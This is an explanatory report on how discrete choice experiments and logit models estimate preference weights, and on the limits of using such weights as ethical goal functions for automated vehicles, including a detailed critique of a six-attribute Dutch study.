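# Scaling designed choice experiments to the high-dimensional situations autonomous systems face

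## How a choice experiment turns choices into weights

A choice experiment is a survey in which people choose between options that a researcher describes by a few set features. The researcher infers how important each feature is to people from the pattern of their choices, instead of asking them directly, and expresses it as a set of numbers. Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and George Woodworth developed the method in transport and market research in the early 1980s, and economists have since used it to study environmental policies, power stations and medical treatments.

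A few researchers have proposed a less familiar use for weights estimated from people's choices in moral dilemmas. An automated vehicle could add up the weights for each action available to it and take the action with the best total. But the survey describes each option in a table of perhaps six rows, whereas the vehicle has to act on a real street, where a cyclist may be half hidden behind a van and traffic may have worn a painted line faint. Most of the difficulty in scaling the method comes from this difference.

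### Attributes, levels and choice tasks

The features that describe an option are its attributes, and each attribute can take one of several levels. For example, physical harm is an attribute, and "minor injury" is one of its levels. In a choice task, the respondent sees two or more options side by side, each with one level for every attribute, and picks one option.

The OECD's *Discrete choice experiments*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, works through a survey of 1,200 Italians on a new generation of nuclear power plants. Five attributes described each plant: its distance from the respondent's city, how much it would reduce nuclear waste, emissions and electricity bills, and the public investment that came with it. In each task, respondents chose one of two such plants or "none".

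That third answer is the opt-out. Without it, people who dislike both options must pick one, and the researcher would read their choice as approval. This mattered in Italy, where about 23% of respondents chose "none" in every task. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) applied the format to driving, with two possible vehicle actions and a "no choice" column. The opt-out fits driving a little less well, because an Italian who rejects both plants keeps the present electricity supply, while a vehicle that does nothing is still moving and somebody may still get hurt.

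### From utility to probability

To get from choices to weights, the researcher needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one is random utility. Each option has a utility U, a number for how good it is in the chooser's eyes, and the person takes the option with the highest U. The researcher can account for only part of that number:

U = V + error

V is the part that depends on the attributes in the table. The error covers everything else that moved the person, such as a consideration the survey left out or a lapse of attention. V is normally a weighted sum:

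V = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + …

For an attribute with distinct levels, the researcher picks one level as a baseline, gives it weight zero, and estimates a weight for each of the others. If the baseline is "no injury", the weight on "minor injury" measures how much worse a minor injury is than no injury.

Because the error is out of sight, the researcher can predict choices only as probabilities, and those depend on what one assumes about the error. The logit model assumes that the errors of different options are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a curve close to the familiar bell shape. The probability of choosing option i is then

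P(i) = exp(V of i) / [sum of exp(V) over all the options]

where exp(V) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. An option's probability rises with its own V and falls as the V of any rival rises. Train (2012), in *Logit*, a chapter of a standard textbook, puts the model's popularity down to this short formula and the ease of interpreting it. R. Duncan Luce first derived it in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities alone, and in 1974 Daniel McFadden completed the proof that ties it to the Gumbel error.

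### A vehicle at a solid line

Suppose an automated vehicle can stay in its lane and cause an injury, or cross a solid line and hurt nobody. Suppose also that a survey has produced a weight of −1.2 for the injury and −0.6 for crossing the line. (The numbers are invented, and small, to keep the arithmetic easy.) Staying has V = −1.2 and crossing has V = −0.6, so

P(cross) = exp(−0.6) / [exp(−0.6) + exp(−1.2)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) ≈ 0.65

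The model predicts that about 65 people in 100 would have the vehicle cross. A vehicle that used the same weights to decide would cross every time, because the score for crossing, −0.6, is higher than the score for the alternative, −1.2.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities, which is 0.6. Adding 10 to both utilities leaves the probability at 0.65, because the same factor then multiplies the numerator and the denominator and cancels. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, an online course in transport modelling from TFResource, proves this for any number of options. A utility is therefore good or bad only relative to the utilities of the other options. An option with a V of −0.6 is more likely to be chosen than one with −1.2, but less likely than one with zero.

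The size of a single weight doesn't mean much either. Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues, in a guide to choice experiments in environmental valuation, point out that multiplying every utility by the same positive constant doesn't change which option is best. Analysts therefore fix the spread of the error at a standard value, which makes the weights smaller when answers are noisier. If a second group of respondents had the same priorities but answered twice as erratically, their weights would be −0.6 and −0.3, and the predicted share for crossing would drop to 0.57. The ratio between the weights would stay the same, with an injury counting as much as two crossings of a solid line in both groups. Researchers can therefore sensibly compare ratios between surveys, rather than single weights.

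The formula implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what other options are available, a property called "independence from irrelevant alternatives". This is a problem when a vehicle has similar options. Suppose it can cross the line in two nearly identical ways, one starting a tenth of a second later. We would expect the 65% who favour crossing to divide between them. The logit model instead gives the two crossings 78% between them and cuts staying in lane from 35% to 22%. TFResource gives the classic example, which uses a red bus and a blue bus. The ranking of actions stays the same, so the error does not affect a vehicle that takes the action with the highest V, but it does distort a forecast of what people would choose. Richer models relax the assumption, and the most important one later in this report is the mixed logit, in which weights vary from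 person to person according to an estimated distribution.

### Finding the weights

In practice the calculation runs backwards. The researcher has the choices and wants the weights. The standard method is maximum likelihood: try a set of weights, compute the probability that the model gives to each choice people really made, multiply those probabilities together, and adjust the weights until the product is as large as possible. (Software adds up logarithms, which comes to the same thing and avoids vanishingly small numbers.)

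If 65 of 100 people facing the solid-line task choose to cross, the product is largest when the model's probability of crossing is 0.65, which requires a utility difference of ln(65/35), or about 0.62. The data therefore determine the difference between the two weights but not the weights themselves. Weights of −1.2 for the injury and −0.6 for crossing the line fit these answers just as well as −0.7 and −0.1, or −3.0 and −2.4. Asking another ten thousand people the same question would not help, because the task always pairs staying with the injury and crossing with the line.

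The remedy is to vary the attributes independently. Some tasks must pair an injury with a crossed line, others must keep the injury the same on both sides, and a further attribute such as delay must vary too, so that people face real trade-offs throughout. Each weight can then be estimated separately from the choices. A full factorial design uses every combination of levels, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three attributes with three levels each give 27, and the Italian survey had 576. Researchers therefore use a fraction of the combinations. In an orthogonal design, the levels of different attributes are uncorrelated across the chosen combinations. Such a design reduced the Italian survey to 64 pairs, split into eight blocks of eight so that each respondent answered eight tasks.

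The OECD states that a fractional design can lose some or all of the interactions, which are cases where the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another. If people mind a crossed line much more when the crossing also injures somebody, the design may not detect this, and the weighted sum will simply add the two harms.

Gros and colleagues used a different kind of design, called D-efficient, in which software looks for the set of tasks that should leave the least joint uncertainty about the weights, given a prior expectation of what they are. Each answer then provides more information, though the gain depends on the expectation being roughly right. Participants in their pilot study balked at scenarios that paired a severe or fatal injury with little or no psychological harm, so the researchers had to restrict those combinations. Attributes need to vary freely to be statistically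 independent, and no algorithm can remove the limit that arises when some combinations aren't believable.

If one person makes eight choices, whatever is peculiar to that person affects all eight, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent makes the weights look more certain than they are. The OECD gives a rough correction, which is to multiply each standard error by the square root of the number of tasks per person. For eight tasks, this nearly triples the standard error.

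### What a reader can check

The list of weights shows which attributes count and by how much. Anything not on the list has no effect on V, and an injury counts twice as much as a crossed line. A reader can also work out what would change a decision. Crossing the line scores 0.6 higher than staying in lane, so if crossing also caused some further harm with a weight of −0.7, the model would favor staying in lane. A critic who thinks an injury should count five times as much as a crossed line can see which number to dispute. This makes a logit model inspectable, which is only one of several things people mean by transparency.

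A visible weight can still be misleading. If respondents assume that a solid line means oncoming traffic, and the table has no row for oncoming traffic, then the −0.6 for crossing the line partly reflects their fear of a head-on collision, even though it is labeled "legality".

Inspection also requires someone to have filled in the table. A survey designer does this by hand, but a vehicle has camera images, and other autonomous systems have pages of text. There are broadly three ways to get from such material to a utility.

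An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a trained neural network uses to represent a text or an image. Training tends to produce similar lists for similar inputs, such as two photographs of a cyclist at dusk. A researcher can put these numbers into V in place of the attributes and estimate a weight for each. The formula is still a logit, but a reader can't learn anything about injuries or solid lines from a weight of −0.3 on the 212th number.

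An extractor is a language or vision model that reads the scenario and automatically fills in a value for each named attribute, for instance "minor injury if the vehicle stays, solid line if it crosses". The weights apply as before and remain readable, but the values may be wrong. If the extractor overlooks the injury, staying in lane has V = 0, the predicted share for crossing falls from 0.65 to 0.35, and the vehicle stays and hits someone, even though every weight is correct. Measurement error is the gap between an attribute's recorded value and its true or intended value.

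A learned term is a number that a neural network computes, typically from an image or a text. The researcher adds it to the weighted sum of named attributes to capture what the table misses: V = weighted sum + learned term. Suppose the network returns −0.7 for crossing, given an image of the street. Crossing now totals −1.3, below the −1.2 for staying, so the decision changes from crossing to staying. A reader can see that the learned term changed the decision, and by what margin, but not what in the image was responsible.

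### The ethical goal function

The proposal to run autonomous systems on weights of this kind is recent. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, describe ethical goal functions as explicit numerical utility functions that society, or a representation of it, creates with the help of science and technology. They credit the term to another of their 2019 papers and to a 2018 paper that Leon Kester, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, wrote with Peter Werkhoven and Mark Neerincx. Their function scores a whole transition, made up of the situation beforehand, the action and the situation afterwards. It can therefore penalise a vehicle for crossing a line even if nobody gets hurt, which a function of outcomes alone could not do.

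They also wrote down a weighted sum. Each member of society distributes weights that add up to one over clusters of measurable parameters, and the function adds up everybody's results. They compare this to voting and want the function updated at regular intervals, just as elections are held regularly. People state their weights directly in this scheme, whereas a choice experiment infers them from their choices. Gros and colleagues think inferring the weights can be more accurate, because people often struggle to say what their preferences are.

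Aliman and Kester concede in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) that a full elicitation over all possible future scenarios is infeasible, so society can only approximate its goal function. They also recommend making such functions public, which is useful only if the public can understand them.

Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, took up the idea in Britain and tried to give it democratic legitimacy through a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops. Faced with a choice between an injury and a broken road rule, survey respondents wanted the vehicle to minimise harm, which agrees with the weights of −1.2 and −0.6 in the solid-line example. But workshop participants strongly suggested that vehicles must always obey the rules. No finite weight can guarantee this, because a large enough harm on the other side will outweigh it.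 A society that wants no exceptions to a rule has to impose it as a constraint outside the sum, which Aliman and Kester allow.

Researchers outside the goal-function literature had already been applying choice models to moral decisions. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*. They value these models for being easy to interpret, but warn that ordinary weighted-sum versions can mislead in moral contexts, where people often rely on emotion, rules of thumb or a conviction about someone's rights. They see promise in combining choice models with machine learning, which predicts better and can use text and images. However, their evidence is indirect, because the machine-learning studies they reviewed covered choices of all kinds rather than moral choices specifically.

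A more basic objection is that a single list of weights averages away moral disagreement. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, answer it with a latent class model, which sorts the population into a few groups, each with its own weights. An action's score is its average utility across the groups, weighted by group size. In the solid-line example, suppose both groups put staying in the lane at −1.2, but one puts crossing at −0.6 and the other, stricter group puts it at −2.0. If the strict group is 30% of the population, crossing averages −1.02 and still beats staying. Once the strict group passes about 43%, the vehicle stays in its lane. This averaging assumes that a unit of utility means the same in both groups, but the unit depends on how noisily each group answers. A group that chooses very consistently will have large weights, and so more influence than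 its size warrants.

Gros, Kester, Werkhoven and colleagues combined the two lines of work by estimating a goal function with six attributes for automated vehicles from people's choices.

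## A six-attribute ethical goal function for automated vehicles

Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus. Most were students (78%), and four in five were between 18 and 24. The researchers excluded two after checks on attention and consistency. The other 87 each answered 24 choice tasks drawn at random from a pool of 30, which gave 2,088 choices.

Each action in a task had six attributes, each with four levels. Physical harm ranged from none to death, psychological harm from calm to lasting trauma, and environmental harm from minimal to large-scale destruction. Legality ranged from following the rules to a severe violation, such as running a red light. The other two attributes described the person at risk. Moral responsibility ranged from someone who dashed into the road without looking to someone who was pushed. The last attribute was "fair innings", a term from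 medical ethics for the idea that everyone should get a certain span of life. Its levels ranged from people over 80 to children.

Most of this list comes from *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), in which 100 participants rated the relevance of candidate attributes from 1 to 5. The later study kept five attributes on the grounds that they had consistently ranked highest, and added environmental harm because participants had suggested it. The choice of attributes matters as much as their weights, and the earlier scores don't quite support the reason given for it. Perceived vulnerability, such as a disability that makes it hard to get out of the way, ranked third in both life-or-death and everyday scenarios, and damage to the car ranked second in everyday scenarios, yet neither is among the final six. Legality was included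 despite scoring only 2.42 in life-or-death scenarios.

### A fixed rule for severe harm

The pool held 12 "critical" tasks, in which both actions led to a severe injury or a death, and 18 "non-critical" ones, in which both led to a minor injury or none. No task set a severe harm against a mild one. Gros and colleagues expected people to avoid the severe harm every time, in which case the answers would contain no information about the other attributes. Their goal function therefore works in two stages:

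1. If one action causes at most a minor injury and the other causes a severe injury or a death, the vehicle takes the first.
2. If both actions fall in the same group, the vehicle adds up the weights and takes the action with the higher total. Critical and non-critical situations have separate weights.

The first stage is an assumption based on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated everything else. The only pilot whose size is reported had ten participants. Most people would probably accept the rule in most cases. But the levels don't record how many people get hurt, so the rule would have a vehicle slightly injure everyone in a bus queue to spare one person a severe injury. Participants in the main survey had no chance to object.

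The rule also depends heavily on the boundary between "small fracture" and "disability", because the vehicle switches to a different set of weights if its estimate of an injury moves from the first to the second. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that there will be grey zones around this boundary, and that a vehicle would have to classify situations quickly and reliably.

### Combinations that people found incoherent

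In the pilot, pairing severe injuries with little psychological harm confused participants, so Gros and colleagues allowed only the two highest levels of psychological harm in critical tasks.

Health researchers routinely exclude combinations that no health service is likely to offer, since little is lost by not knowing what people think of them. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* advises against offering respondents a diagnostic service that is free, open day and night and close to everyone. *Understanding the preferences of younger women for the delivery of a service* removed mammograms at home from its design on clinicians' advice. In *Preferences and willingness to pay for early childhood healthy lifestyle initiative outcomes*, a programme for selected children always had to cost more than one for all children.

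A vehicle's designers can't rule out combinations in the same way, because they can occur on the road. For example, someone may die instantly, without distress and with no one close to them nearby. The critical model has no weight for "no distress" or "low distress", so the vehicle would have to use one from the non-critical model or a guessed value.

The restriction also didn't remove every odd combination. A death could still appear with moderate distress, which the survey illustrates with a temporary reluctance to use the roads again. Respondents presumably took the distress to be a relative's, which the definition allows. But then the attribute refers to one person when it appears with a death and possibly to another when it appears with an injury, and a single weight covers both.

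Adding attributes makes this worse. Six attributes form 15 pairs that have to be believable together, and twelve attributes form 66.

### The positive weight on severe injury

In the critical model, a severe injury has a weight of +0.455 and a death has −0.697. Based on the tables, the zero point appears to be arbitrary, so the positive weight need not mean that a severe injury makes an action more attractive.

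Setting a baseline level to zero is called dummy coding. Choice Modelling Academy's *Coding of categorical variables* (2025) describes the alternative, effects coding, which makes an attribute's weights sum to zero. In *Dummy and effects coding variables in discrete choice analysis*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2022) show that the two are equivalent and that a sizeable number of published articles have misread effects-coded results. The critical tasks have only two harm levels, so dummy coding would set one of them to zero and effects coding would give +0.58 and −0.58, but the published pair of weights fits neither. Gros and colleagues state that the first level of each attribute is the baseline, but the first level of physical harm is "no harm", which never occurs in a critical task.

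The reported parameter counts support this. The critical model has 23 parameters and the non-critical one has 25, which is one for every level that occurs plus three constants, one for each possible answer. A constant measures the general preference for an answer, whatever its attributes. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so the data can determine only 16 and 18 of these parameters, respectively. For example, if we add 5 to both harm weights and subtract 5 from the constants for the two actions, every predicted probability stays the same. The plus sign is therefore meaningless, but the gap of 1.15 between the two levels shows that respondents thought death was worse, as expected.

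The same is true of the other attributes, so the weights are easier to read as differences from the mildest level that occurred. The table restates Gros and colleagues' estimates this way.

| Attribute and its levels, mildest first | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: none, minor, severe, death | n/a, n/a, 0, −1.15 | 0, −1.12, n/a, n/a |
| Psychological harm: none, low, moderate, severe | n/a, n/a, 0, −0.55 | 0, −0.21, −0.55, −2.01 |
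| Responsibility of the person at risk: full, partial, none, victim of outside factors | 0, −1.40, −1.89, −1.47 | 0, −0.11, −0.49, −0.68 |
| Fair innings: over 80, 50–70, 20–49, child | 0, −0.33, −1.77, −1.30 | 0, +0.19, −0.15, −0.32 |
| Legality: legal, minor, moderate, severe violation | 0, −1.71, −1.24, −1.87 | 0, −0.60, −0.67, −1.01 |
| Environmental harm: minimal, low, moderate, high | 0, +0.49, −0.41, −0.60 | 0, +0.02, −0.20, −0.66 |

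### What the weights would have a vehicle do

In an example task from Gros and colleagues, both actions cause a minor injury and low distress. The first hurts a person over 80 who is the victim of outside factors, breaks a minor rule and does heavy environmental damage. The second hurts a younger adult who bears no responsibility, involves a severe violation and does minimal environmental damage. The non-critical weights favour the second action by 0.29, so the model predicts that about 57% of people will choose it (leaving aside a small difference between the constants). Legality and age count against it, but environmental harm adds 0.66 in its favour, enough to reverse the result. Yet when asked which of the six attributes a vehicle should never consider, respondents named environmental harm most often (23%).

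The critical weights produce stranger decisions. Suppose one action severely injures a person and involves a minor infraction, such as briefly crossing into a bus-only lane (the survey's example). The other action is fully legal but kills the person, and everything else is equal. The first scores −1.71 and the second −1.15, so the vehicle takes the fatal action.

The respondents probably did not want this, since all of them said that a vehicle should always take physical harm into account and only 13% said the same of legality. Other critical weights also look wrong. A minor infraction counts as worse than a moderate one, and low environmental damage counts as better than almost none.

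A likely cause is the small number of tasks. The 12 critical tasks give 12 comparisons between actions, but predicting those comparisons takes 15 numbers (14 differences between levels and one between the constants). Twelve results can't determine 15 unknowns, so the rest of the information has to come from how often people refused to choose. They refused in 3.4% of all answers, a rate that implies about 29 refusals among the 837 critical choices. The non-critical model has 18 tasks for 17 unknowns, which is barely enough, and its weights are more orderly, with legality and responsibility both getting steadily worse from one level to the next.

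Other designs have more choice tasks relative to the number of parameters they estimate. *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care* used ten versions of its survey, with 18 tasks each, for eight attributes with three levels. *Differentiated Care Preferences of Stable Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy in Zambia* had only 14 tasks in all, but its model had nine parameters.

### What an accuracy of 63.8% means

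Gros and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to test how well their models predict choices. They split the choices into five parts and predicted each part with models fitted to the other four. Accuracy averaged 63.8% and ranged from 57.5% to 66.6%.

Gros and colleagues left out the "no choice" answers and scored only choices between the two actions, and they compare this accuracy with the 50% that random guessing would achieve. Although each task had three possible answers, a 33% baseline would overstate the models' performance. If we count every "no choice" answer as a miss, because the models never predict one, accuracy drops to 61.6%.

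Rho-squared, which measures how much better a model fits than a starting model, was 0.43 for critical tasks and 0.46 for non-critical ones. These figures match the easier comparison, in which the starting model gives each of the three answers a one-in-three chance. A model that ignored all six attributes and used only the 3.4% refusal rate would already reach about 0.25, so more than half of the apparent fit comes from how rarely people refused to choose.

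The accuracy also applies to a narrow set of situations. The five parts of the data had 417 or 418 choices each, which suggests that the researchers split them by individual choice rather than by person or task. If so, the models were predicting more answers to the same 30 tasks, mostly from people whose other answers were in the training data. The six attributes allow 4,096 descriptions of an action, but 30 tasks can show at most 60 of them. How well the weights predict choices in new scenarios is unknown.

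Disagreement among respondents also limits accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.29, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. A single list of weights predicts the same answer for everyone who sees a task, so at best it can predict the majority's answer every time. With an alpha of 0.29, those predictions would be right roughly three-quarters of the time, assuming that respondents chose the two actions about equally often overall. On this rough calculation, 63.8% is about halfway between chance and the best accuracy that one list of weights could achieve for this group. Gros and colleagues interpret the low agreement as real moral diversity and suggest describing it with mixed logit or latent class models.

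The 63.8% comes from simplified models. Before cross-validation, Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several weights, leaving about 14 parameters per model. The weights in the table come from the fuller models, for which they give no cross-validated accuracy.

### Correlations between the weights

Gros and colleagues simplified the models because many of the estimated weights were strongly correlated. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in absolute value for 13 pairs in the critical model and 30 pairs in the non-critical model. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret such correlations as evidence about moral thinking. The weight on severe trauma correlates with the weight on severe injury (0.68) and with the weight on a fully responsible victim (0.87), and they take this to suggest that people combine these concerns when they judge how serious an outcome is.

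But a correlation between two estimates describes the researcher's uncertainty. It measures how far one weight would have to move to fit the same answers if the other were different. In the solid-line example, the data fixed only the difference between the two weights, so their estimates would be perfectly correlated whatever people thought about injuries and rules.

The tables support this more modest reading. "Fully responsible" is supposed to be a baseline with its weight fixed at zero, so it should have no standard error and no correlation with other weights. Yet it has a standard error of 0.53 and that correlation of 0.87, as one would expect if the model had more parameters than the data can determine. The correlation of 0.76 between being a victim of outside factors and moderate environmental damage has no obvious moral meaning, and Gros and colleagues allow that it may be an artefact,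 but the same doubt applies to the other correlations.

People may well link these concerns. Several respondents wrote that responsibility mattered less to them when the person at risk was a child. The model would need an interaction term for "child" and "fully responsible" to test this, but the study estimated no interaction terms. It would also need weights that vary from person to person to show whether people who care a lot about one attribute also care a lot about another.

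### Limits and the feedback loop

Gros and colleagues present the function as a proof of concept. They stress that the weights reflect the preferences of Dutch university students, that the dilemmas were hypothetical, and that people facing complicated tables may use shortcuts that hide their real preferences. They also note that people may answer differently when they see a more realistic scene instead of a text table, a question the group studied separately using text, images and 3D video in Gros's dissertation (2026).

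Only 19% of respondents thought the six attributes fully covered what a vehicle should consider. Many wanted to know about the weather or how certain the outcomes were. Gros and colleagues answer that the vehicle would account for these factors when it estimates the level of each attribute. That keeps the list of weights short, but it moves much of the difficulty into a perception system that the experiment didn't include.

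Respondents often called fair innings ethically questionable, and some pointed out that German law forbids choosing between people by age, yet age influenced their choices. A regulator who can read the list of weights can demand the removal of the one for fair innings. But if the researchers then refitted the model to the same choices, attributes that overlap with age in the design could pick up part of its effect. In the non-critical model, for example, the weight on a child correlates at 0.77 with the weight on severe trauma.

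To revise the function over time, they propose a "Socio-Technological Feedback Loop" with four connected parts. Governance checks the vehicle's rules against the law and moral limits, design turns public preferences into rules, development builds and tests the system, and operation sends experience from the road back to the other three. They next plan to show people simulated decisions with the reasons for them, such as which attributes had priority, and ask them whether they agree. Repeated disagreement could lead to adding interaction terms or new attributes, and other countries could estimate their own weights.

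Such a test would probably catch the bus-lane decision, since few people would accept a death to uphold a minor traffic rule. Working out what to fix would be harder, because the objection alone wouldn't show whether the weight on legality reflects what respondents wanted or results from using only twelve critical tasks. If the small number of tasks is the cause, the researchers would need a larger design before they could trust any new weight.

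## How many attributes a design and its respondents can bear

A survey with more tasks would give more precise weights for the six attributes in the vehicle study. But more than six attributes matter on a street, and people who doubt that choice experiments can handle "high-dimensional" situations may mean any of three things.

Calling a situation high-dimensional may mean that its list of known attributes is long. A researcher might want to include thirty, such as speed, visibility and the number of people at risk. That many attributes produce a very large number of combinations and try respondents' patience, but better survey design can ease both problems.

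"High-dimensional" may mean that the situation arrives as raw text or images. A photograph of a junction is millions of pixel values with no labelled attributes. It makes no sense to ask people how much they mind a change in one pixel, so somebody first has to turn the photograph into attributes, by hand or with an extractor, or into an embedding.

Or they may mean that some considerations matter to people but researchers haven't listed them. Designers can't vary an attribute they haven't thought of, and a larger sample doesn't help. Researchers have to find these considerations by asking people, or by studying the choices a model keeps getting wrong.

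### The arithmetic of long lists

A profile is a complete description of one option. The vehicle study's six attributes have four levels each, which allows 4⁶ = 4,096 profiles. Each attribute has three main effects, which are the weights of its levels other than the baseline, for a total of 18. Each of the 15 pairs of attributes can also have 3 × 3 = 9 interaction terms, for a total of 135.

| Four-level attributes | Profiles | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way interactions |
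|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,096 | 18 | 135 | 540 |
| 12 | about 17 million | 36 | 594 | 5,940 |
| 30 | about 10¹⁸ | 90 | 3,915 | 109,620 |

The number of profiles matters least, despite its alarming size, because researchers can estimate a weighted sum without testing every profile. Going from six attributes to thirty multiplies the number of main effects by only five, but the number of two-way interactions by 29.

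The vehicle study already had too few critical tasks for its parameters. Estimating the effects of thirty attributes and all their two-way interactions would require at least 4,005 different tasks, one for each parameter. If each person answered 24, 167 people could between them answer every task once. The equations would then be solvable, but the estimates would be far too noisy to use.

Interactions between attributes are often too large to ignore. Mao and Kessels (2026), in *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies*, point out that people can't judge how bad a severe migraine is without knowing how long it lasts. They also revisit a survey on which health treatments the public would prioritise. In that survey, the type of treatment interacted with the severity of the disease and with the patient's age, and these interactions mattered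 more than some of the main effects.

### What better designs save

D-efficient designs need fewer respondents because they use more informative tasks. In a task with two options, the information from one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the person picks the first option. This product is largest, at 0.25, when people split evenly. If 95% of people would pick the same option, it drops to 0.0475, so about five such answers provide as much information as one answer to an evenly split task. Design software usually starts with a random set of tasks and changes one attribute level at a time, keeping any change that increases the overall information.

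Because p depends on the weights, the designer must assume something about them beforehand, and Mao and Kessels describe three ways to do so. The designer can guess specific values, average over a range of plausible values, or set every weight to zero, which treats people as indifferent to everything. The designer also has to assume a form for the model, and a design that suits a plain weighted sum may measure interactions badly. Mao and Kessels therefore search for designs that do reasonably well whether or not the model includes interactions.

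Their search method beat an established one in all 144 settings they simulated. The older method's designs were 92.6% as efficient on average, so they would need about 8% more respondents for the same precision. This gain is useful but small compared with a 29-fold increase in interactions.

Partial-profile designs shorten each task by varying only some of the attributes. The survey planned in *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* shows four of 14 attributes in each task. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* used eight attributes and showed five at a time. A note above each task set the other three at the same level for every treatment, such as a 0% risk.

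This works well if an attribute's weight stays the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. It is less suited to testing whether the weight does stay the same. Suppose a driving survey had thirty attributes and each task varied a random five. Each attribute would vary in a sixth of the tasks, but any pair would vary together in only one task in 43.5 on average. The vehicle study's 2,088 choices would then include about 348 for each attribute and 48 for each pair, and each pair has nine interaction terms to estimate.

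The fixed attributes can also provide evidence about interactions if their levels change from task to task. For example, both options might involve a minor injury in one task and a death in another, and the researcher could check whether people care less about legality when a death is involved. Mao and Kessels point out that an attribute involved in several interactions should therefore be held constant more often. But respondents then have to read the fixed levels too, so the design saves them less effort than intended.

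Grouping attributes can also shorten the task. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes a survey on lung disease with 15 attributes in several domains, such as respiratory symptoms and mental problems. In each task, some domains are "folded in", so that all their attributes share one level, and others are "folded out" with separate levels. A folded-in domain is quick to read, but researchers can't tell from the answer which of its attributes mattered.

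An adaptive design chooses each task based on the person's earlier answers. Someone who has shown no interest in legality would see fewer tasks about it, leaving more for choices between options they value about equally. This depends on reliable early answers, because careless ones can lead the survey to test the wrong trade-offs. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) uses a related approach to help a person find the best item in a large database by asking about small subsets of attributes. The approach depends on those subsets including the attributes that matter to that person. That is a reasonable assumption for a car buyer, who may care about only five attributes, but a public goal function also needs weights for attributes that most people seldom think about.

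Researchers also need less data if they estimate with a shrinkage prior, an assumption that pulls poorly supported estimates towards a default value. Hierarchical Bayes, for instance, pulls each person's weights towards the population's, and *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) credits it with better estimates for individuals who have answered only a few tasks. For interactions, the natural default is zero. The health survey gives this some support, since its designers planned for interactions between treatment type and five other attributes, and only two were significant.

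Rare combinations have the least data, so their weights are pulled hardest toward zero. An interaction between "child" and "fully responsible" might come out near zero because people don't care about it or because hardly any task included it. To tell which, readers would need to see the uncertainty beside each weight.

### How much people can take in

The best direct experiments suggest that people can cope with many more than six attributes, though survey designers are usually advised to be cautious. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which presents an open-source survey platform, caps designs at six on the grounds that fatigue rises sharply beyond that.

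In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) start from the dilemma that respondents may take shortcuts if a table has too many rows, but may infer missing attributes from the visible ones if it has too few, which they call masking. For example, respondents might infer oncoming traffic from a solid line. *What Service Characteristics Are Important to Patients Treated in Musculoskeletal Physiotherapy Services* dropped travel costs to reduce the burden on respondents but kept the number of follow-up treatments, so patients may well have assumed that more appointments meant higher travel costs.

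Masking also makes overload hard to study, because an extra row adds both information and effort. Bansak and colleagues got around this with "filler" attributes that tell people nothing about the core ones. For a study of US Senate candidates, they asked 2,489 people to guess 16 possible fillers from a candidate's party, age and views on same-sex marriage and health care. They kept the five fillers for which no core attribute shifted people's guesses by more than seven percentage points. About 4,100 other people then each made 15 choices between candidates described by the four core attributes and anywhere from zero to 35 fillers. (The largest tables also included fillers that hadn't gone through the guessing stage.)

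Without fillers, sharing a respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 19.8 points, averaged over the other attributes. This effect never fell below 14.7 points, even in the longest tables. In a second sample with less survey experience, the effect of agreeing on same-sex marriage fell further, from 19.0 points to 12.2 with 35 fillers.

Most of those fillers were irrelevant, such as the name of a famous relative, and people could simply skip them. A second study, with 3,307 people choosing hotel rooms, used up to 18 fillers that guests might care about, such as what the pillows were made of. The effects shrank more:

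| Core attribute of the room | Effect with no fillers | Effect with 18 fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean view instead of mountain view | 17.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Free standard internet instead of paid fast internet | 30.3 points | 13.1 points |
| King bed and small couch instead of queen bed and large couch | 9.8 points | 3.7 points |

Bansak and colleagues stress that the effects shrank at about the same rate, so their relative sizes hardly changed. This matters because only the ratios have to be right in a goal function. But longer tables make those ratios harder to measure. When the effect of an ocean view falls by half, estimating it with the same relative precision takes more than four times as many answers. Weak effects can disappear, as the penalty for being a 72-year-old candidate did with 35 fillers.

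The number of tasks seems to matter even less. In a companion study, Bansak and colleagues had people make 30 choices in a row between presidential candidates. The effect of a candidate's party was 26 points in the first task, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth.

These results probably overstate how many attributes respondents could handle in a survey about driving dilemmas. Bansak and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a senator is a familiar task and that less common subjects may be harder. Their filler attributes also had to be unrelated to the core ones, whereas people closely associate physical harm, psychological harm and responsibility.

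Stable averages can also hide how people reach their answers. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports interviews with respondents to a survey that used darker colours for worse symptoms. Some just counted colours, and others overlooked differences in how long the symptoms lasted. Someone who counts dark cells gives every attribute the same weight, and in the logit estimates those weights will look like considered trade-offs.

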